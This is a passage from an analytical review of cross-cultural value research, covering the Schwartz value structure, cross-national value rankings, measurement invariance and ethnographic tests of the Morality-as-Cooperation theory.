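In both clusters that clearly failed, openness to change and self-enhancement bunched together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. Strack and Dobewall measured the same flattening with a different statistical method.

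Student samples are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. The German-speaking and Nordic cluster came almost entirely from non-students and fitted well, while the last cluster in the table was mostly students and its values were badly out of order. The most useful comparison is between the two clusters drawn mainly from the European Social Survey. Both used the same questionnaire and survey procedures and relied on general populations, but the circle holds in the German-speaking and Nordic cluster and fails in the eastern European one.

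Region alone doesn't explain the flattening. Steinmetz and colleagues note that eastern European samples from other surveys fell into a cluster with the values in nearly the right order. But more than a third of that cluster's matrices came from students, and its statistical fit was poor. Student samples may well hide some of the flattening in poorer countries, where university students are often less typical of the population. They can't explain the difference between Austria and Turkey in the European Social Survey, which samples the general population in both countries.

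### Unmet needs

Rudnev and colleagues explain the flattening with Abraham Maslow's idea that people turn to self-actualisation once they have met their needs for food and safety. Where survival is a daily worry, most people concentrate on self-protection. As a country gets richer, more people are able to pursue growth, and they begin to differ in how much they do so, which creates the second axis.

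The explanation fits the link with income, but income was only a stand-in, and none of these studies measured whether people's needs were met. Strack and Dobewall provide some indirect support. Across countries, the share of variance on Growth versus Self-Protection correlated at 0.81 with how highly the average respondent rated growth values relative to self-protection values. After they controlled for this average, development explained only a further 0.6% of the variance, which was not statistically significant.

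They also knew that the correlation could be partly an artefact, because the average and the variance come from the same answers. When nearly everyone in a country rates security near the top of the scale, respondents have little room to differ. A simulated respondent who gave the same answer to every item also landed near the average respondents from Israel, Latvia and Turkey, so uniform answering may have shifted some national averages.

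The European countries that give growth values the lowest priority also tend to have the flattest value structures. Whatever the cause, structure and priorities are therefore less separate in practice than in principle.

Other explanations predict much the same pattern. Fontaine and colleagues suggested that people in agricultural and industrial economies face the conflict between growth and security less often. This would fit Schwartz's theory that the structure comes from the consequences of acting on values. The German sociologist Helmut Klages argued that modernisation leads some people to combine social values such as justice with personal values such as self-direction, which people had previously treated as alternatives. On that view, the second axis appears when people start combining values in this way.

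History is harder to separate from income, since most of the flat structures in Strack and Dobewall's data come from formerly communist countries. But Turkey, which has no communist past, had the weakest second axis of all in its 2008 sample. Rudnev and colleagues also cite a 2011 study of Brazilian physicians by Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia, which used a different values questionnaire. It found that the stability of the structure was related to living conditions in the physicians' households and communities. Physicians in one country have similar schooling, so poor education is unlikely to explain the difference.

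### Schooling and response style

Rudnev and colleagues found that among countries with similar incomes, those with more years of schooling had flatter structures, with stronger correlations between neighbouring values. Less educated respondents may find a values questionnaire confusing, and confused answers would blur the structure. But if this were the main cause of the flattening, countries with more schooling should have rounder structures.

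They suggest that schools may teach children to sort goals into those that serve others and those that serve themselves. They also warn that the result may come from confounding. Income and schooling correlated at 0.26 to 0.63, depending on the year, and when two correlated predictors are in the same model, one can take on a misleading sign. Comparing more and less educated people within the same country would be a better test. For now, the country averages do not support the idea that poor schooling flattens the circle.

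Uniform answering is a more serious possibility. It was more common in less developed countries, and in Strack and Dobewall's samples it correlated at −0.71 with the share of variance on Growth versus Self-Protection. But a person who rates everything highly raises both ends of each axis together, so the habit should shrink the shares of both axes in the same proportion. Instead, the share on Social versus Person Focus was unrelated to it. Slovakia in 2008 is a clear counterexample, with the strongest Social versus Person Focus axis in the dataset and less than 5% of the variance on Growth versus Self-Protection. Turkey in the same year is more ambiguous, because uniform answering was at its highest there and both axes were weak.

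Excluding respondents who answer most items identically doesn't seem to make the circle round. Bilsky and Janik's working paper describes dropping everyone who gave the same answer to more than 16 of the 21 items, and the published analysis of the same survey rounds still found a sharper contrast in more developed societies.

### Abstract wording and Schwartz's reply

Schwartz responded to poor results in less educated populations mainly by replacing the abstract terms of the SVS with portraits. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) reports that the developers simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

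Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, gave the portraits to representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. They report structures similar to the theoretical one in all three countries, and that the values related to background, personality, attitudes and behaviour as predicted. Schwartz later acknowledged that a few of the ten values were hard to tell apart among Black South Africans and Ugandan girls, but said the structure was still much better than those the SVS had produced in the same countries.

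So abstract wording probably explains much of the earlier failure in Africa. It can't explain the flattening in Europe, because the European Social Survey uses portraits. Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49-group study, the broadest recent test to include groups outside Europe, used the newest portrait questionnaire and still found a closer match on Growth versus Self-Protection in more developed countries.

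Rudnev and colleagues consider it highly implausible that the same measurement bias would appear in three different instruments. The argument is reasonable but somewhat overstated, since the World Values Survey adapted its items from the European Social Survey. The agreement is therefore between two formats, abstract terms and portraits. The formats also gave different results for self-transcendence and conservation, which were positively correlated in the portrait surveys, but negatively correlated among teachers who took the SVS and not significantly correlated among students who took it.

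Schwartz can also reply that his theory predicts only the order of the values, which a moderately flattened ellipse preserves. This defence is fair for most countries, but it fails when the second axis almost disappears, because the order around the circle depends on telling its two sides apart. If the circle flattens to a line, security and universalism both sit at the social end, and small errors determine their order. In the mixed cluster of Steinmetz and colleagues, security fell between universalism and tradition, and benevolence between universalism and self-direction.

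### How little is known about Africa and South Asia

Most of the evidence on poorer countries comes from places that are poor only by European standards, such as Ukraine, Romania and Turkey. There is very little data from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where more than a third of humanity lives. Of Steinmetz and colleagues' 318 matrices, eight were from Africa and one was from India. Seven of the African matrices fell into the mixed cluster that failed, but that cluster also contained samples from every other region in roughly equal shares, so the failure can't be attributed to Africa.

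The 49-group study included 400 people in Ghana, 490 in South Africa and 963 in India, together 3.5% of its respondents. The Ghanaians were 23 years old on average and varied very little in age, which suggests a student sample. Rudnev and colleagues cover many more countries, but they do so by adding the World Values Survey, which has only one item for each of the ten values. They interpret its results cautiously and consider only the general trends.

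The 2001 South African sample is the best African data because it was large, representative and, according to Schwartz, covered eight languages. But a resemblance to the theoretical structure doesn't show how long the second axis was. If the European trend continued at lower incomes, the poorest countries would have almost no second axis. But the trend may level off, or it may depend on something about eastern Europe and Turkey that has little to do with income.

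## Whether people everywhere rank values alike

Researchers studying value priorities have mostly looked for differences between countries. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities instead and found more than they expected. They claim that the average ranking of the ten values is roughly the same in most nations, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, though many individuals may rank them differently.

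### The average order

Schwartz and Bardi's main evidence comes from samples of adults in 13 nations. Some samples represent a whole country, and others a narrower population, such as factory workers in Shanghai. The researchers then checked the results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. All respondents completed the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), and the researchers centred each sample's averages around 4.

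| Value | Average rating, 13 nations | Standard deviation between nations | Rank, 13 nations | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 0.27 | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 0.18 | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4.38 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 0.47 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 0.39 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
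| Hedonism | 3.73 | 0.52 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 0.39 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 0.55 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To find out how closely individual nations follow this order, they correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

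These correlations can be high even when the rankings differ a lot. American students' averages correlate at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet the Americans rank hedonism third instead of seventh and universalism seventh instead of third. Much of the agreement comes from tradition and power, which both groups rate well below the other values. Without those two, the correlation falls to about 0.55.

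The clearest exceptions are the Black African samples. Teachers and students in Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and other African countries gave conformity the highest average rating and rated self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at 0.57.

Poor measurement may explain part of this. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, respondents did not clearly distinguish several of the values. But random error would also make the African samples disagree with one another, and they agreed closely. Each African nation's correlation with the rest of Africa averaged 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, compared with 0.80 and 0.73 with the worldwide average. The African samples seem to share a ranking that differs from the worldwide one, though they come from a handful of countries and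 from people with more schooling than most of their compatriots.

### Why groups might converge on one order

Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what groups need from their members. The most important need is cooperation within families and other close groups, because constant conflict would endanger the group. Members must also work hard and solve new problems. Finally, they must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing.

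Benevolence directly supports cooperation. Self-direction motivates people to work and innovate, satisfies them personally and rarely harms others. Universalism helps people get on with strangers, which matters less than harmony within their own group and may even weaken solidarity when groups are in conflict. Security and conformity prevent friction but discourage innovation. Pursuing power often means exploiting others, although Schwartz and Bardi think groups must tolerate some power-seeking to reward effort and justify their hierarchies.

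They call this account tentative, and they developed it to explain an order they already knew. Because it balances three needs, it could probably have explained a somewhat different order too. Tradition, for instance, contributes to group solidarity, so a high rank would also have made sense. They explain its low rank by arguing that tradition concerns abstract beliefs and symbols more than everyday behaviour.

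Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the African ranking is easier to test. The African respondents came from large households, with more than ten people on average, where people have little privacy and need strict norms to live together. If household size is the cause, Africans from small households should rank conformity lower and self-direction higher than those from large ones. Schwartz and Bardi don't report this comparison.

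If neighbouring nations had copied one another's priorities, they should resemble their own region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the regional correlations were on average only 0.01 higher than the worldwide ones, so copying between neighbours is an unlikely explanation for the similarity. This result doesn't rule out influences that reach most of the world, such as modern schooling.

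The common order also appears early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports it among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, who answered a picture-based questionnaire. This fits the idea that adults teach children the values their groups need, but it also fits an innate tendency. The children lived in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, so the study doesn't show whether children in Africa or Asia share this order.

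### Similar countries, different people

Researchers can divide the variance in people's ratings of a value into a part between countries and a part within them. The variance would be entirely between countries if all Germans gave tradition one rating and all Brazilians gave it another, and none of it would be between countries if the two had the same average rating.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, examined whether people in different countries rank values alike. They used three datasets, each with a different questionnaire: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Values linked to autonomy,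 relatedness and competence were important everywhere. Conformity was the only value on which people tended to agree within a country but differ between countries.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, provide numbers that allow a rough estimate of the shares. They compared 60 countries in the World Values Survey, two at a time, on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values. The average difference between two countries was *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within countries. If the countries' averages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, in the same units, the expected gap between two of them is

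2τ/√π ≈ 1.13τ

A gap of 0.39 makes τ about 0.35. The share of variance between countries is then

τ²/(1 + τ²) ≈ 0.11

About 11% of the variance lies between countries and 89% within them. The true share between countries is probably higher, because random error in the survey's single-item measures adds to the variance within countries. If half of the variance within countries were error, the share between countries would rise to about 19%.

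When only a small share of the variation in values lies between countries, nationality is a poor guide to a person's values, but people can still disagree about them. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a study of therapists in 12 European countries, found a similar pattern and attributed it to people differing in their values wherever they come from.

Nearly everyone ranks the values at the top of the average list above those at the bottom, but people hardly agree on the order of those in the middle. In *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018), 210 German students rated benevolence at 5.39 and power at 2.94 on a six-point scale, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.07. If the ratings were normally distributed and unrelated, only about 3% of the students would put power above benevolence. Conformity and tradition averaged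 4.22 and 4.10, with larger standard deviations, and on the same assumptions 47% would put tradition above conformity.

### How much two populations overlap

Hanel, Maio and Manstead argue that psychologists exaggerate group differences by reporting only the gaps between averages. They prefer to report the overlap between two distributions. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it is

overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2)

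where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a point. Even a conventionally large difference of *d* = 0.8 leaves an overlap of 69%. The average overlap between two countries was 84%, compared with 97% between women and men and 96% between income groups. Countries were therefore very similar, but less so than any other kind of group they compared.

This helps correct national stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence for a shared ranking. In the study, two groups count as more similar than different if they overlap by more than 50% and their medians differ by less than half the length of the scale. Two normal distributions overlap by more than 50% unless their averages are more than 1.35 standard deviations apart, a gap that is rare for values.

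The overlap also shrinks when several values are compared together. Suppose two countries differ by 0.39 standard deviations on each of ten unrelated values. They overlap by about 85% on any one value but only 54% across all ten, because the small differences add up. Real values are related, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

People in different countries might also rate the same abstract value highly but mean different things by it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people for concrete examples of values. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value. This makes it less likely that people in different countries agree only on the words.

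### Whether the averages are comparable

The European Social Survey's short questionnaire failed early tests of scalar invariance, which is needed to compare countries' averages, but longer questionnaires do better. Cieciuch and colleagues describe a comparison of Poland and Germany in which a 40-item version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. They attribute this to the additional items, which make partial invariance easier to reach.

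The Bayesian alternative keeps the short questionnaire, but assumes that the small differences it allows between countries average zero. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 0.2 points. The method can't correct for an item that differs greatly in one country. Simulations suggest that variances of up to 0.05 do not distort substantive conclusions, though this may not hold for conclusions that depend on very small gaps between averages.

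*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries*, a broader analysis of the European Social Survey, is more encouraging about comparing countries. It covers 261 samples and 374,565 respondents from 2002 to 2024, and concludes that researchers can compare countries' average value patterns if they pool the rounds, but that results from a single country in a single round may not be comparable. Of the 35 countries that took part more than once, only 17 showed even metric invariance over time, so apparent changes in a country's priorities may reflect changes in how people understand the questions.

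Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect scalar invariance in their 49-group study, but they maintain that metric invariance is enough to compare value hierarchies. This seems too generous, since a hierarchy is a ranking of average scores. In the table above, a half-point bias in favour of conformity would lift it from fifth place to second, while the same bias in favour of power would still leave power almost two points below benevolence. Imperfect invariance therefore casts much more doubt on the order of the middle values than on the gap between the top and bottom ones.

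Scalar invariance doesn't show whether different values can be compared within one country. Each value's average depends on how its items are worded, and people will agree less with a harshly worded item than a mild one. The World Values Survey's power item, for example, is about being rich and owning expensive things. If the power items are harsh in every language, power will rank last everywhere for that reason alone.

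Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the choice of items affected the ranking by randomly splitting each value's items in half 20 times. The two halves produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This shows that no single item determines the order, but both halves came from the same pool of items. Better evidence comes from 200 Israeli students who completed both the SVS and a very different questionnaire. The average scores for the ten values correlated at 0.95 between the two.

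### Whether people give flattering answers

People may rate benevolence highly because they know they are supposed to. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves favourably rated values no more important than other people did. They also point to studies in which values predicted behaviour, including voting, purchases and choice of medical specialty.

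Both replies concern differences between people, whereas the ranking is based on averages. If everyone added one point to their benevolence rating to look good, the average would rise by a point, but the ratings would predict behaviour just as well. A measure of individual vanity would not detect the exaggeration, because everyone would exaggerate equally. Schwartz and Bardi say that explaining the common ranking means explaining why some values are more socially desirable than others. If so, the ranking may be a more accurate description of what people think they should care about than of what guides their decisions.

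The German students also rated how important the values were to their country. Power ranked last for the students themselves but third for Germany, while benevolence fell from third to seventh. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much their compatriots care about others, and they found similar misperceptions in Brazil and the United Kingdom. But they compared these perceptions with people's ratings of themselves, which may be flattering. The students may have been too cynical about other Germans, too generous to themselves, or both.

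### Where the order holds and where it diverges

Power appears to have the most consistent rank. It came last in all three worldwide averages, and also among Singaporean teachers, American students and the German students. Benevolence nearly always ranks near the top, but Singaporean teachers put security slightly ahead of it, and conformity came first in the African samples.

Self-direction and universalism rank high on average, but less consistently. Self-direction ranked only fifth among the Singaporean teachers and was unusually low in the African samples, while universalism ranked seventh among American students. Hedonism varied most between nations in the student samples, and ranked third among American students but eighth among Singaporean teachers. Tradition varied even more than hedonism across the 13 nations, but its average was so low that it usually ranked near the bottom.

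Because groups around the world rank values in much the same order, Schwartz and Bardi argue that a group's ranking is informative only when compared with the international norm. The Singaporean teachers ranked benevolence second, but their rating of it was almost exactly the international average for teachers. They ranked tradition only seventh, yet they rated it, along with security and conformity, about one standard deviation higher than teachers in other nations did. Researchers could extend this reasoning to AI systems.

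## Ethnographic records and the seven morals of Morality-as-Cooperation

Questionnaires reach only people who can answer them, so they miss many of the societies that anthropologists have studied. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues instead used ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a community. Their theory, Morality-as-Cooperation (MAC), claims that people in every culture regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. It also predicts that cultures will rank the seven differently.

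### Seven problems of cooperation

MAC takes its categories from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. In a non-zero-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so everyone can gain or everyone can lose. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that the problems behind the seven morals are non-zero-sum, and that both biology and culture supply solutions. The table adapts a summary in *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019).

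| Moral | Problem | Solution | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources with kin | Caring for relatives | Neglect, incest |
| Group | Coordinating when everyone gains by acting together | Loyalty, unity, following local conventions | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Exchange that free riders can exploit | Returning favours, avenging injuries | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Bravery | Disputes over resources | Displaying strength and courage | Cowardice |
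| Respect | Disputes over resources | Deferring to superiors | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | Disputes over resources | Dividing what is in dispute | Favouritism |
| Property | Disputes over resources | Recognising prior possession | Theft, trespass |

The first three problems pose different obstacles to cooperation. Someone who helps a relative loses something by it, but a gene for helping can still spread if the relative is likely to carry it too. For full siblings, who share half their genes by descent, the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody is tempted to cheat, and people only need to know what others will do. In an exchange, each side does better by taking without giving. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, leaves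 cheaters worse off when the same people keep meeting.

### Why giving way can pay

The other four morals are ways of settling disputes, and the hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows how they work. Suppose two individuals want a resource worth 4 points. A hawk fights until it either wins the resource or is injured and loses 10 points. A dove never fights. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3, while two doves average 2 each. A third strategy is to fight for a resource one already holds and give way otherwise. If each individual holds the resource half the time, the average payoffs to the strategy in each row are as follows.

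| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against someone who respects possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Respects possession** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The two sides' payoffs add up to −6 if both fight and to 4 otherwise. The loss from fighting makes the dispute a non-zero-sum game, because both sides benefit from avoiding a fight.

A population of doves avoids all fights, but a single hawk among them would get 4 points instead of 2, so hawks would spread. If hawk and dove are the only strategies, the population settles at 40% hawks, where both strategies average 1.2 points. If everyone respects possession instead, each averages 2 points, and the population is stable because a newcomer would average only 0.5 playing hawk or 1 playing dove.

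Strength can settle the dispute in the same way. Both sides display how well they could fight, and the weaker one gives way. An individual who ignored the displays would fight the opponents most likely to win. MAC counts both bravery and deference as cooperative because a display prevents a fight only if someone defers to it. If the resource can be divided, two equally powerful rivals can take half each.

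This simple version of the model doesn't explain why societies protect owners, since the payoffs would be the same if everyone gave way to newcomers instead. Nor does it explain why anyone would call giving way right, only why it is advantageous. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this second problem in a commentary printed with the 2019 article. He asked why people don't just like cooperation, as they like ice cream, given that rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any notion of duty. Curry and colleagues reply that other people impose the demands of cooperation on us, and that some things promote cooperation whether we like it or not. Moral rules therefore feel external and objective, unlike private tastes.

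### Reading the ethnographies of 60 societies

To test the content claim, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that anthropologists have indexed by subject, paragraph by paragraph. They took a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and at least one trained ethnographer who had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language.

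They collected the paragraphs indexed under "Ethics" or "Norms" and added others through keyword searches. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs (606,556 words) from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

For each of the seven behaviours, coders decided whether a paragraph showed that people in the society considered it good or bad. Words such as "virtuous" or "duty" counted as evidence, and so did condemnation of the opposite behaviour. Just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough. The rule for fairness was stricter because dividing a resource counted only if it settled or prevented a conflict. Ordinary sharing did not count.

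Two of the authors coded every paragraph and settled their disagreements. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The table reports this coder's initial agreement with the authors as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The other columns give the results after all three discussed their differences and agreed on every paragraph.

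| Moral | Initial agreement (kappa) | Positive paragraphs | Negative paragraphs | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.52 | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Group | 0.47 | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocity | 0.66 | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Bravery | 0.65 | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Respect | 0.56 | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Fairness | 0.14 | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |
| Property | 0.75 | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |

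Kappa for fairness was low even though the coders agreed on 87% of the paragraphs. Most paragraphs had nothing to do with fairness, so chance alone would have produced 85% agreement, given how often the authors and the third coder each found it. Both found fairness in 22 paragraphs, the authors alone in 37, and the third coder alone in 148, because that coder had included generic sharing. Agreement on the other morals was moderate to good. Curry and colleagues add that the coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or irrelevant, but never about whether it was positive or negative.

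### No counterexamples, but many gaps

Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admire open stealing because it shows dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property, so they still counted as a society that values doing so.

Wherever the ethnographies recorded a society's attitude to one of the seven behaviours, the attitude was favourable. Six of the seven morals appeared in more than half of the societies. The coders found an average of 4.4 morals per society, with all seven among the Hokkien of Taiwan but only one among the Somali. In Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry described the result by saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," which is a broader claim than the data support.

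Curry and colleagues argue that the gaps mostly reflect thin records rather than an absence of those morals. They found more morals in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (r = 0.43). Their explanation is reasonable, but the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies in the number of morals found. They also suggest that broad categories were easier to find than narrow ones. For example, there are many ways to help a relative, but they coded for only one way to be fair.

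However, thin records also make counterexamples harder to find. If 28% of the world's societies disapproved of fair division, nine randomly chosen societies would still all approve of it about 5% of the time. For property, where 54 societies supplied evidence, the chance of finding no disapproval would be that high only if about 5% of societies or fewer disapproved. The study is therefore good evidence that few societies reject property, but a sizeable minority could still reject fair division.

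Broad categories can also hide disagreement. Reciprocity, for example, covers both returning favours and taking revenge. Curry and colleagues cite earlier cross-cultural research in which 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate. They present this as support for the theory, but the other 78 societies did not regard such vengeance as legitimate.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

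Hand coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, tried a quicker method on the rest of the archive. They listed words and phrases associated with each moral and its violation, asked five colleagues for more, and expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. Two of them then removed irrelevant entries, such as synonyms for "member" that referred to male genitalia. The dictionary includes "cousinly" for family, "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "split the difference" for fairness.

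A program then counted how many words from each list appeared in 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics", about 1.6 million words of text. The paragraphs covered 256 societies, including the original 60. Alfano and colleagues used the hand-coded paragraphs to convert the word counts into predictions of whether a moral was present. "Bravery" became "heroism", which includes generosity, so the two sets of figures for that moral are not directly comparable.

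| Moral | Hand coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, other 196 | Lowest regional share of words | Highest regional share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% | 0.67% (South America) | 1.13% (Asia) |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% | 0.19% (Oceania) | 0.57% (Europe) |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% | 0.09% (North America) | 0.21% (Europe) |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% | 0.27% (North America) | 0.91% (Europe) |
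| Respect | 58% | 92% | 81% | 0.13% (South America) | 0.38% (Oceania) |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% | 0.02% (North and South America) | 0.06% (Asia) |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% | 0.08% (Middle East) | 0.19% (North America) |

The program's predictions matched the hand coding in about 80% of paragraphs, but this agreement is less impressive than it seems. Human coders found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared. The program found 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 94% of paragraphs on family values. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

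False alarms accumulate when researchers combine the paragraphs about each society. The program wrongly flagged family values in about a fifth of the paragraphs that lacked them. If one flagged paragraph is enough to count a society as having family values, and the errors are independent, a society with ten paragraphs, none of which mention family values, has about a 90% chance of being counted.

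Alfano and colleagues recognise that the program overestimates prevalence. They argue that it probably does so about equally in the original 60 societies and the other 196, so the true prevalence should be similar in both groups. But for every moral, the program's predictions were between 7 and 19 percentage points lower in the other 196, so the true prevalence may be somewhat lower there.

The paper describes the differences between regions as minor, and the effect sizes are small compared with the variation between individual paragraphs, most of which contained no words from any given list. The regional averages differ more noticeably, with words for heroism over three times as common in ethnographies of Europe as in those of North America. This could reflect what people in those regions value, or what interested the ethnographers who visited them.

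The method also doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval, since a sentence praising family loyalty and one condemning it would score the same. The larger study therefore shows that anthropologists often use words related to the seven morals when they write about ethics, but it doesn't test the claim that people everywhere approve of the behaviours.

Reading some of the paragraphs turned up possible counterexamples. The !Kung San of southern Africa, according to one ethnographer, attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Ethnographers also describe people admiring daring theft among the Bedouin, Greek shepherds, the Pashtun and the islanders of Wogeo in Oceania. Alfano and colleagues think these cases show competition between morals, with bravery outweighing property, rather than rejection of any of them. That explanation fits the thefts well, especially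 cattle raids on enemies, but it fits the !Kung less well because the quoted passage describes indifference to bravery and mentions no rival moral that outweighs it. MAC can accommodate that indifference only if the !Kung have little need for contests of strength or settle them in some other way.

### What the coders did not look for

Coding for seven morals can show that they are widespread but not that the list is complete. Only 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs, or 22%, contained evidence about any of the seven. Many of the rest may have expressed no moral judgement. However, Curry and colleagues say the ethnographies also discussed honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality, some forms of purity, and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect. They leave open whether the theory can explain these.

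Three of the four published commentaries press this point. Bloom argues that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and that someone outraged by a man having sex with a pig is not upset about his being a bad cooperator. He also considers hitting someone without cause a more basic wrong than cowardice or disrespect for property. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, cite India's prohibition on killing cows, which they say persists even when it leads to starvation. The philosopher David Wong cites Confucian rituals, which people value partly for their beauty, and the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. The fourth commentator, Herbert Gintis, thinks the results support his own account of how human cooperation evolved.

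Curry and colleagues reply that harm is not a moral category of its own. On their account, people condemn battery because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment because it supports cooperation, and judge some harm between competitors to be neutral. Similarly, they argue that people moralise disgust when avoidance solves a social problem, such as the disposal of corpses, but not when they merely avoid rotten food. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* nonetheless objects that MAC neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions. Curry and colleagues treat sexual morality as cooperation about sex, in which infidelity, for example, breaks an exchange and poaching someone's partner resembles theft.

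These replies yield testable predictions, but they also show how flexible the theory is. Curry and colleagues suggest that killing cows may be taboo because cows are like mothers, symbolise the group, deserve gratitude or signal wealth. With four possible explanations for one taboo, it is hard to imagine a taboo that the theory could not explain. In reply to Wong, they accept that a fulfilling life includes beauty and autonomy, but say that only cooperative goals are moral, which excludes by definition some of the cases that might count against the theory.

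Curry and colleagues' treatment of conflicts has a similar weakness. They predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only if it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Smith and Kurzban object that people often refuse to weigh larger gains against smaller ones. Most people say it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and they judge it equally wrong when all six are their siblings, even though they say they would be more willing to do it in that case. Curry and colleagues answer that people apply evolved morals as rules, without calculating the consequences in each case. That is plausible, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because people who follow a rule may condemn an act whether or not it serves a larger form of cooperation.

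Bloom also asks whether utilitarians who reject special duties to kin, or anarchists who reject deference, would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues call such people outliers and note that they looked for such views in the survey and found none. The survey was better suited to finding a society's prevailing morals than its dissenters' views, so finding none is weak evidence about how common such dissent is.

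### Whose words the ethnographies contain

An ethnography records what an outsider noticed and how the outsider described it. The archive's definition of "Ethics" lists loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, and cowardice and neglect of kinship duties as examples of wrongdoing. Indexers following it would have picked out paragraphs on several of MAC's topics. The coding rule added to the problem by counting "property rights" as moral approval even if the phrase was the ethnographer's and the community had no equivalent.

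Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is mostly in English and contains outsiders' descriptions of people's morals rather than their own accounts. It also can't show how the young differ from the old, or the rich from the poor, within one society. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns that coded ethnographic databases suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The gaps matter most here, because an ethnographer who sees people praise courage will probably write it down, while one who lives among people indifferent to courage may never think to mention it. Curry and colleagues say they found no explicit statements of indifference and would have noticed any, but ethnographers may rarely make such statements.

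### Shared morals in different orders

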